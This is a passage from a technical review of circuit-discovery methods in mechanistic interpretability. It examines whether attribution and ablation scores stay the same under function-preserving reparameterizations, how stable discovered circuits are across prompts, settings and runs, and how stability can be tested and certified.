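The last section's 300% faithfulness score came from setting a constant to zero. The location of a network's constants is partly arbitrary, and so is the scale of each component's activation. A reparameterization can change both without changing the output for any input. If a circuit describes how the model works, it shouldn't depend on which equivalent version of the weights a researcher analysed.

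The toy network has a = x and h = a + b − 2. One way to rewrite it makes a ten times larger and divides its outgoing weight by ten:

a = 10x, h = a/10 + b − 2

Another subtracts 5 from a and adds 5 to the constant in h:

a = x − 5, h = a + b + 3

All three versions compute y = ReLU(3x − 2). The table gives scores for a at the clean input x = 1, with x = 0 as the corrupted input. Ablation effects are drops in y, and the counterfactual difference is the clean activation minus the corrupted activation.

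| Score of a | Original | Scaled by 10 | Shifted by −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Counterfactual difference × gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Resample ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting the shifted a to 0 is the same as setting the original a to 5. This increases y from 1 to 5, so a component that raises the output now seems to lower it. When we test the circuit {b} by zeroing a, its faithfulness is 0% in the original model and 500% in the shifted one. When we instead resample a from x = 0, its faithfulness is 0% in both.

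### Why some scores stay fixed

Suppose a rewriting replaces a component's activation v with v′ = Av + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector, and adjusts the later weights to compensate. By the chain rule, the gradient g becomes g′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g, so

v′ · g′ = v · g + c · g′

(v′_clean − v′_corrupted) · g′ = (v_clean − v_corrupted) · g

Activation times gradient is therefore unchanged by any A, but it changes when a constant is added to the activations. Attribution patching instead uses the difference between the original and counterfactual activations, where the constant also cancels, so it passes both tests in the toy network.

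If the rewriting replaces an activation v with v′ = Av + c, setting v′ to zero is the same as setting v to −A⁻¹c, so in general zero ablation gives the same result only if c = 0. Resampling gives the same result because it inserts v′_corrupted, which has the same effect downstream as v_corrupted had before. Mean ablation does too, because the mean changes in the same way as the activations.

These results apply to whole vectors. Suppose a head writes (3, 4) to the residual stream and the gradient there is (1, 1). The two coordinates contribute 3 and 4. After a rotation that turns the head's output into (5, 0), the gradient is (1.4, −0.2) and the contributions are 7 and 0. The total is still 7, but a method that scores single coordinates would now discard the second coordinate.

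### Rewritings that a transformer allows

The same algebra covers the main cases. The table assumes that we score whole vectors at the place where the rewriting acts.

| Rewriting | Raw activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Difference × gradient | Zero ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron permutation | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Positive rescaling | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
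| Change of basis in a head | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Only its length is fixed | Only its length is fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Folding normalisation gains | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Moving a constant | Changes | Fixed | Changes | Fixed | Changes | Fixed |

#### Neurons

Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights always leaves the model's function unchanged, and each neuron keeps its scores. The selected circuit can change only if the method depends on the order of the neurons, for example by breaking ties by index or removing edges in a fixed sequence.

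Rescaling works only with certain activation functions. Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024), in *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, describe the ReLU case. Since ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x) for any positive α, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the model's output. Leaving out the bias breaks the equivalence. If we double the toy model's weights into h but not its bias of −2, and then halve the result, y at x = 1 is (6 − 2)/2 = 2 instead of 1.

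GELU doesn't allow this rescaling, because doubling its input from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by about 2.3. Many recent models use SwiGLU layers, in which each neuron multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear value. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that we can rescale the linear value and compensate in the outgoing weights, as long as we leave the gate unchanged.

#### Attention heads

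An attention score is the dot product of a query vector q and a key vector k. For any invertible matrix M,

((Mᵀ)⁻¹q) · (Mk) = q · k

so we can change the basis of the keys if we make the opposite change to the queries. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only a rotation shared by both, which is narrower than necessary.

Rotary position encoding narrows the choice of M. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. M must be compatible with all these rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) reports that this leaves one rotation and one positive scale per pair. For a head with 64 dimensions, the free parameters fall from 4,096 to 64.

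Position encoding doesn't restrict the value vectors, so any invertible change of basis on them leaves the model's output unchanged if the output matrix reverses it. Kim notes that query heads that share a key head all need the same rescaling.

Changing the basis inside a head doesn't change its attention pattern or what it writes to the residual stream. Circuits made of whole heads are therefore unaffected, but comparisons inside heads may not be. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that cosine similarities and singular values computed between two heads' internal vectors can depend on the chosen bases. The subspaces of the residual stream that the heads read from do not depend on that choice.

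#### The residual stream and its normalisation

Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's output exactly unchanged if we also rotate the weights of every layer that reads from or writes to the stream to match. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) explains that all layers must share one rotation because the stream connects them, but each attention head can have its own internal basis. By his count, these choices of basis account for about 1.47 million of GPT-2's 117 million parameters.

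The type of normalisation limits which rotations preserve the model's function. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which no rotation changes. LayerNorm also subtracts their mean, and the result can depend on the rotation. For example, subtracting the mean turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if we first rotate (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), we get (0.71, −0.71). *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) specifies that a rotation under LayerNorm must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

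Both types of normalisation usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain γ, and LayerNorm adds a shift β. We have to move these into the next layer before rotating:

W′ = W diag(γ), b′ = b + Wβ

This rewriting is exact if the change is made in every layer that reads the normalised vector. Moving β also moves a constant, so it changes the result of zeroing the normalised vector. Rescaling the whole stream is only approximately equivalent, because normalisation usually adds a small number to the divisor.

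The stream's coordinates are arbitrary because we can rotate them, but the neurons are not. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so we can reorder neurons, and sometimes rescale them, but we can't in general mix them. So a circuit can sensibly include neuron 52 of a layer, but coordinate 52 of the stream means something only in one particular basis.

#### Constants

Attention weights sum to 1, so a constant vector added to a head's values adds a constant vector to the head's output at every position. We can move this output term from the head to the layer's output bias without changing what the model computes, but zeroing the head then no longer removes it. We can't move constants freely between layers, because that would change the input to the layers in between.

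Adding the same constant to every score at one attending position also leaves its attention pattern unchanged. Bento derives a measure of how strongly a head's scores can depend on position. Changes of basis don't affect this measure, but Bento acknowledges that adding such a constant can. The same caution applies to breaking attention scores down into pairs of features, because a term that is equal at every position has no effect on attention, however large it is.

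### Rescaling transcoder features

An edge in an attribution graph has the weight z_s (d_s · g_t), the source feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the target's gradient. Suppose the transcoder uses ReLU. Multiplying the source's encoder weights and bias by α and dividing its decoder vector by α turns the edge into

(αz_s)(d_s/α · g_t) = z_s (d_s · g_t)

so the source's scale cancels. The target's scale doesn't. If we multiply its encoder weights and bias by β, its pre-activation and all its incoming edges grow by the same factor. Edges of 3 and −1 become 30 and −10 for β = 10. Dividing their absolute values by the total gives 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases, so this normalisation removes β.

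The influence, completeness and replacement scores pass this check because they all use normalised edges. The relative conservation residual also passes, since β multiplies both the gap and the denominator. But raw edge weights into different targets aren't comparable, and if the cutoff on them is fixed, rescaling a target can change the graph. *DifFRACT*'s cutoff of 0.001 keeps an edge of 0.005, but dividing the target's scale by ten reduces that edge to 0.0005 and removes it. A cutoff relative to each target's total incoming weight avoids this.

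Some transcoders don't allow such rescaling. If a transcoder keeps only its k largest activations, enlarging one feature can push another out of the top k. If features have individual activation thresholds, we have to rescale the thresholds too.

#### Re-expressing a transcoder or retraining it

When we rewrite the original model, we can usually rewrite its transcoder to match. Reordering or rescaling an MLP's neurons requires no change at all, because the transcoder uses only the layer's input and output. If R rotates the stream, and the MLP's input and output rotate with it, the transcoder becomes

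W_enc′ = W_enc Rᵀ, W_dec′ = R W_dec, b_dec′ = R b_dec

Every feature activation and edge should then be the same up to rounding. This tests the analysis software, but not whether a new transcoder would learn the same features.

Training a new transcoder on the rewritten model addresses that question, but any difference in the results could have several causes. The random seed affects what a transcoder learns, and common optimisers such as Adam depend on the basis because they adjust the step size separately for each coordinate. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, one also has to retrain on the original model with several seeds and compare the amounts of variation.

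### Tests on trained networks

Engineers use rewrites like the toy model's rescaling by 10 to compress real models. Kim gives examples of compression methods that equalise the weights of adjacent layers, move scale from activations into weights, or rotate internal representations. A researcher who downloads a compressed model may get a different parameterization from the one in an earlier study.

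Kim ranked attention heads by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, then rescaled queries against keys, or values against outputs, without changing the model's predictions. In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was only one in three. Ranking by ablation gave the same top three every time. In the most extreme case, accuracy after removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads was 50.92% using one version's ranking and 94.84% using the other's, although the two lists differed in only four heads.

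This result applies to methods that rank components by gradient size alone, but not directly to attribution patching, which multiplies gradients with respect to activations by the difference in those activations. Kim proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order, as long as the gradients aren't zero.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, ran a test closer to circuit discovery by selecting half of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, before and after rescaling each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. The two selections were compared by Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Selecting the units with the highest activation variance gave an overlap of 0.346, about the same as two random selections. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights cancels the scale factor, and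 selecting by this product gave an overlap of 1.000.

Karasan rotated the residual streams of five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The method being tested estimates how many directions a passage's activations span, then uses this estimate to judge whether the passage contains the evidence for an answer. Rotation changed the estimate in a median of 79% of cases and the judgement in 26%. In a matched control, rerunning the method with a new random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 judgements, so randomness can't explain the difference. The method compares the activations with a copy in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately, and this copy depends on the basis.

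These studies tested pruning scores and measures of representations. Two arXiv searches for papers from 2025 onwards found no study that ran such a test on a discovered circuit or an attribution graph. Based on the algebra, patching scores with matched prompts would pass, and zero-ablation scores could fail when the rewriting moves constants. Algebra alone can't show whether the surrounding software, with its cutoffs, search order and rounding, would pass.

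A score can also pass this check without being useful. For example, a method that gives every component a score of 1 would pass. Kim found that balancing the scales before ranking led to the same heads being selected in both versions of the model, but that removing those heads could still damage the model.

### The same function through a different mechanism

Implementation invariance is a similar but stronger requirement. Sarpong and Commey define it as requiring that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. The paper that introduced integrated gradients proposed it for attributions to inputs. It makes sense there because the question is how the output depends on the input.

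For internal components, it asks too much. Consider a second toy network:

a = 0, b = 3x, h = a + b − 2, y = ReLU(h)

The second network also computes ReLU(3x − 2), so its input should get the same attribution. But *a* does nothing in this network, so noising it has an effect of 0 instead of 1. A method that had to give *a* the same score in both networks would be wrong about at least one of them. Circuits are meant to predict the effects of interventions inside a network, so they should differ when the mechanisms differ.

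The rewritings above, by contrast, recode each component's value reversibly. We can recover the original a from the scaled or shifted one, so every patch in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same effect on the output. In the second network, a is always 0, so we cannot recover x from it. Asiaee states the requirement for any two functionally identical ReLU networks, which would include this pair, but proves it only for rescaling.

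Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, narrow the many possible implementations by restricting what a network can learn. They trained small transformers to classify points from labelled examples, and randomly shuffled the feature and label coordinates in every layer on every run. The weights could have adapted to a fixed shuffle, but a random one forces each layer to work with the coordinates in any order. The resulting weights were regular enough to reveal an explicit update rule.

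The constrained and unconstrained transformers, each averaged over five training runs, gave nearly the same probabilities for the correct class (R² above 0.98 on 10,000 tasks). They also responded similarly to changes in the examples. This is good evidence that the two compute nearly the same function, but weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way.

### Can several circuits be right?

Even with fixed weights, more than one explanation may satisfy the usual criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that does. They trained a network to compute XOR. It has two hidden layers of three neurons, which makes it small enough to try every possible circuit.

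Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on all validation inputs when run alone. An interpretation of a circuit assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values are consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

Starting from the algorithm didn't identify a single explanation. XOR can be computed as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of these two algorithms, testing each match by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

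As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further.

These figures partly reflect a lenient test, which required a circuit only to give the right answer, not to reproduce the full network's output values or respond to damage in the same way. Stricter tests would reject some candidates. The networks are also tiny, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They don't settle whether the problem persists in language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should explain why.

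An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which it only has to predict or control the model well enough for its purpose. For readers who want uniqueness, they suggest stricter criteria that account for all of the network's states and justify leaving components out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit wasn't enough to single out one explanation.

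Different circuits can also be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for copying a sequence differed in their edges but largely worked on one another's inputs. So a circuit with a perfect score is evidence that its components are sufficient under that test. Calling them *the* mechanism requires evidence against the alternatives, such as the result of an intervention for which two candidate circuits predict different outcomes.

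### A test procedure

1. Choose rewritings that the architecture allows exactly. Include a rescaling, a moved constant and, if the method scores anything finer than whole vectors, a rotation. Random scale factors between 0.1 and 10 are a reasonable start.
2. Confirm that the outputs match before looking at the circuits. Use 32-bit arithmetic and switch off dropout and reduced-precision matrix multiplication.
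3. Apply the rewriting and then reverse it. Any change in the results after this round trip comes from rounding or randomness and gives a noise level for the comparison.
4. Run the discovery method on both versions with the same prompts, seeds and settings. Re-express any transcoder instead of retraining it.
5. Compare the scores and the selected components. Differences should stay near the noise level, and only components close to the cutoff should enter or leave the circuit.
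6. Include a score that ought to change, such as the raw gradient under rescaling. If it doesn't, the rewriting was too weak to test anything.

Published tolerances for step 2 vary. Kim's example code accepts a logit difference of up to 0.01 and changed predictions on up to 0.1% of inputs. Karasan required identical generated tokens and errors below 0.0001 in both log-probabilities and relative logits. Asiaee reported logits that matched to within 0.00001.

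For a circuit, the tolerance should depend on the smallest effect that matters. If the method discards effects below 0.001, the metric should agree to within about 0.0001. Storing the weights can cause larger errors. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a change of basis can be exact in algebra and still alter the results once the weights return to their stored precision.

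If the results differ by more than the noise, the rewriting that caused the difference points to the reason:

| Rewriting that changes the result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Permutation | Tie-breaking or search order |
| Rescaling | Raw activations, raw gradients or a fixed cutoff on edge weights |
| Moved constant | Zero ablation or activation × gradient |
| Rotation | Scores for single coordinates of the stream |
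| Round trip | Rounding or uncontrolled randomness |

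## Checking that the same circuit is found again

The circuit that an analysis finds depends on the model's weights, but also on the prompts, the corrupted inputs and the settings of the discovery method, all of which another researcher might reasonably have chosen differently. Repeating the analysis with other choices shows how much of the circuit stays the same.

### What to change between runs

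It makes sense to start by rerunning the analysis with nothing changed. If the circuit comes out different, the software has an uncontrolled source of randomness. After that, a researcher can change one thing at a time:

- Resample the prompts. A bootstrap sample draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until it has as many as before. Some prompts appear several times and about 37% drop out.
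- Paraphrase the prompts, or generate new ones in the same way as the originals.
- Change the corrupted input.
- Change a setting, such as the cutoff or the way the method combines scores.
- Keep the circuit and run it on held-out prompts, which played no part in finding it. This tests whether the circuit still works, not whether the method finds it again.

Each repeat should include the step that applies the cutoff, because a small change in a score near the cutoff can add an edge to the circuit or remove one.

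Changing the corrupted input changes what the experiment measures, so a different result isn't always a bad sign. In the indirect-object task, for example, the choice of corrupted prompts determined whether the induction heads looked important.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is again the Jaccard index (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit). Suppose two circuits have 10 edges each and share 6. Together they contain 14 different edges, so the index is 6/14, or about 0.43, even though each circuit contains 60% of the other's edges.

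Some overlap happens by chance. Two random circuits with m and n edges, from a model with N edges, share mn/N edges on average, so

expected index ≈ (mn/N) / (m + n − mn/N)

In a model with 1,000 edges, two random circuits of 10 edges share 0.1 edges on average, so their expected Jaccard index is about 0.005. In a model with only 20 edges, they share 5 on average, and the expected index is about 0.33. An index of 0.43 is therefore strong evidence of agreement in the large model but weak evidence in the small one.

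The index is also lower when the circuits differ in size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports an index of 0.571 between two circuits with 16 and 28 edges. Since 16/28 is 0.571, the smaller circuit must lie entirely inside the larger one. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains (100% here) would make this clear.

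One can also compare scores without a cutoff. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranks all of a model's edges by effect and computes the Spearman correlation between two rankings. This avoids arbitrary changes at the cutoff, but unimportant edges can dominate the correlation, as with the head rankings discussed earlier. Even the smallest model in the study has more than 79,000 edges.

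### How much circuits change with the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small and measured how much each edge's effect varied across prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of about 10% of the mean. An error of this size hardly matters for a strong edge, but it can move an edge near the cutoff from one side to the other.

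They then ran edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on 100 bootstrap samples per task, on newly generated prompts, and on paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task and model | Index, bootstrap | Index, new prompts | Index, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new prompts |
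|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
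| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this standard, and it consists of a single edge.

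In the table, the error on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B is 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new prompts. Two bootstrap samples should differ by about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the two tests probably also differed in something else, such as the source or number of prompts. The gap therefore doesn't show that resampling old prompts is a harsher test than writing new ones.

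A stable circuit can still match the model's behavior poorly. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for subject-verb agreement have an average index of 0.80 across new sets of prompts, but their predictions differ from the model's on 77% of prompts.

Changing the settings also had large effects. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the 28-edge circuit mentioned above came from summing scores and replacing activations with their averages. Using median scores and patching in activations from corrupted prompts instead produced a 10-edge circuit that shares only three edges with it. The Jaccard index is 0.086, and the maximum for circuits of these sizes is 0.36.

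Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of around 0.2. A study that uses this kind of corruption should therefore try several strengths.

### Consistent circuits may not be specific

A method could pass all these tests by returning the same circuit for every task, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both how consistent circuits are within a task and how much they differ between tasks. It covered five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

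For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study selected the 10% of components with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components selected on at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's is, measured on 200 held-out prompts.

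| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific, and circuits made of neurons are the reverse. Neurons are still reused more often than chance would predict, since a neuron selected at random 10% of the time would practically never appear on half of 1,000 prompts. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

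The high reuse of larger components is partly due to how few there are to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit containing 10% of the components has 23, and with integrated gradients more than 90% of the components in the Gemma 2 circuits were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 MLP blocks out of 26 share at least 20, which gives an index of at least 0.77 whatever the task.

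Circuits for other tasks are therefore a better baseline than random circuits. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. The circuits that integrated gradients and relevance patching found for the *same* task had an index of only 0.23. So at this level of detail, a circuit depends more on the method than on the task.

### How averaging can hide a real effect

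Some instability comes from edges that help on some prompts and hurt on others. Suppose an edge raises the metric by 2 when the right name comes first and lowers it by 2 when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, the edge's average effect is 0. On 100 random prompts the average has a standard error of 0.2, so it might be +0.3 in one sample and −0.1 in the next. The edge then enters and leaves the circuit at random, even though its effect on each prompt is large and predictable.

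Averaging absolute values would give this edge a score of 2, but it would give the same score to an edge whose estimated effects are pure noise of the same size. Medians can miss effects that appear on fewer than half of the prompts. If an edge has an effect of 5 on 40% of prompts and none on the rest, its mean effect is 2 and its median effect is 0.

Scoring each group of prompts separately keeps the effect visible if the researcher knows how to group them. Sun did this for addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks, each with its own ranking of edges. Sun then joined subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five families. Problems with the longer number first fell into different families from those with the longer number second. Accuracy on the two versions sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage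 points, a difference that a single circuit for addition would have averaged over.

Whether a model should use the same circuit depends on the prompts being compared. Sun tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on Boolean expressions. In expressions that contain only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them cut its performance by 40%. Once an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so a good model should process the two versions differently. To separate such differences from noise, one can also divide the prompts at random, since any difference between the circuits found on random groups comes from sampling.

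#### Merging token positions

The same cancellation can happen within a prompt. Discovery methods usually make one decision about an edge for all token positions, so they may discard an edge whose contributions at different positions have opposite signs. Merged features in an attribution graph can cancel in the same way.

Merging can also make circuits look too similar. If two groups of prompts use the same edge at different positions, their merged circuits both contain it, which hides the difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges this limitation, citing Haklay and colleagues (2025). As a partial check, it compared how the attribution of shared edges was spread over positions. This spread differed slightly more between circuits from different kinds of prompts than between repeats with the same kind of prompt. The gap in cosine similarity was only 0.002 to 0.006, but it was statistically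 significant.

Position-aware scoring avoids both problems by scoring each edge separately at each position. Prompts of different lengths then have to be aligned by role, for instance by matching the second name in each. Position-aware scoring also requires many more decisions. The prompts in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* have 21 tokens and its largest model has 80,581 edges, so there would be about 1.7 million edge-position pairs to decide on. With the same amount of data, each score would be noisier, and a position-aware circuit could look less stable even if it described the model better.

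### Making circuits more stable

The simplest remedy is to run the method several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Combining three runs raised its circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

Bootstrap selection applies the same idea to scores, keeping an edge only if its score stays clearly above or below zero across resampled sets of prompts. For example, an edge with a mean effect of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9, so it is kept. With a mean of 0.3 and the same standard error, the interval includes zero and the edge is removed. According to Méloux and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) used bootstrapping to improve edge selection. Removing edges with unreliable averages makes the circuit more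 stable, but it may also remove part of the mechanism, because some of those edges have strong effects that cancel across prompts.

#### Stability certificates

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn voting into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p.
2. Find a circuit using the remaining prompts.
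3. Repeat this many times and record how often each component is included.
4. Include a component if that share is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain.

The certificate covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The random deletions remove all r edited prompts with probability pʳ, in which case the edits make no difference. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. The formula follows from this bound and gives the largest r for which a share that starts above τ must stay above one half after the edits.

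With τ = 0.95, r is 5 when p = 0.9 and 0 when p = 0.5. A useful certificate therefore requires deleting most of the data in every run. At p = 0.9, about 20 prompts from a dataset of 200 would remain each time.

The formula shows that r edits can't turn a certified "in" into a certified "out". This is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem that a certified decision stays the same after r edits. Suppose the method always includes a component unless one of five particular prompts is present. If the original dataset has none of them, the component gets 100% of the votes. After someone adds all five, its share falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. It still has a majority, but with τ = 0.95 the procedure would now abstain.

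Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and GPT-2 small. In the best cases, image circuits were 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and language circuits had 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate. This suggests that many of the unstable components were unnecessary.

The certificate covers only small changes to the dataset, and paraphrasing all 200 prompts counts as 200 substitutions. It doesn't cover changes to the corrupted input or the cutoff, and it doesn't show that the circuit is right or specific to the task. The guarantees of Hadad and colleagues, described earlier, complement the certificate. They apply to one fixed circuit and cover the values that its inputs and the components outside it can take.

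### Unreliable method or several valid circuits?

Low overlap could mean that the method picks edges partly at random, or that the model has many interchangeable connections, so that several different circuits validly describe one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note that their results are compatible with both explanations.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the most direct evidence. In its main task, the model copies a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict "D". The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, which let them change the words while keeping the task the same. They added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they used three sets of prompts on each of five Pythia models and removed edges one at a time to find circuits, 75 in total. The chance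 column below is calculated from the average size of each model's circuits.

| Model | Index by chance | Index, same band | Index, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
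| Pythia-1.4B | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the larger models, two circuits typically share fewer than half of their combined edges, but each works almost as well on the other's prompts. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. This fits the second reading, with one exception that isn't visible in the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

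To show that the test could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and using a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that six models used separate components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule was 0.577, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

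Another of the paper's tests is weaker than it looks. The researchers swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But in three of the five models, they made the swap at the last layer, where the vector already contains nearly everything that determines the output, so the test was almost guaranteed to pass.

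Transfer between conditions is therefore the most useful further test, but it must keep only the circuit's own edges. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of any component in the shared core, its accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, enough to make very different circuits look interchangeable. The circuits must also perform the task. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found five circuits with 3 to 12 edges and the same error of 0.69. The errors probably match because circuits this small do almost nothing, not because the circuits are equally good explanations.

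| Result on held-out prompts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The circuits fail even on their own kind of prompt | The method is unreliable |
| They work, and overlap approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows | Earlier differences were sampling noise |
| They work on each other's prompts, but overlap stays low | Several circuits are valid |
| They work on their own prompts but fail on each other's | The mechanisms differ |

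In the third case, the circuits may be variants of one route or separate routes that can replace each other. We can find out by ablating them separately and together. In the OR version of the toy network, y falls only if we ablate both a and b, so they are separate routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* doesn't include this joint test, and leaves open whether the Pythia models have several independent routes for copying.

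## How often published work reports and passes the checks

Much of the evidence on these checks comes from papers written to study them. A typical circuit paper presents a method, a tool or a finding about a model, and any checking is secondary. One can examine whether such papers report each of six checks: node sums, effect sums, exact patching, interventions at least two steps from the source, equivalent rewriting and repeatability.

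Two arXiv searches found no survey of how often papers report or pass these six checks, though a wider search might find one. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) comes closest. It audits whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

### What earlier audits counted

Patching a head can change the model's answer by switching on a pathway that is usually dormant. Concluding from such a change that the head normally helps produce the answer therefore assumes that the patch didn't do this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation had this misleading effect. Lin and Liu want papers to state such assumptions and test at least one of them.

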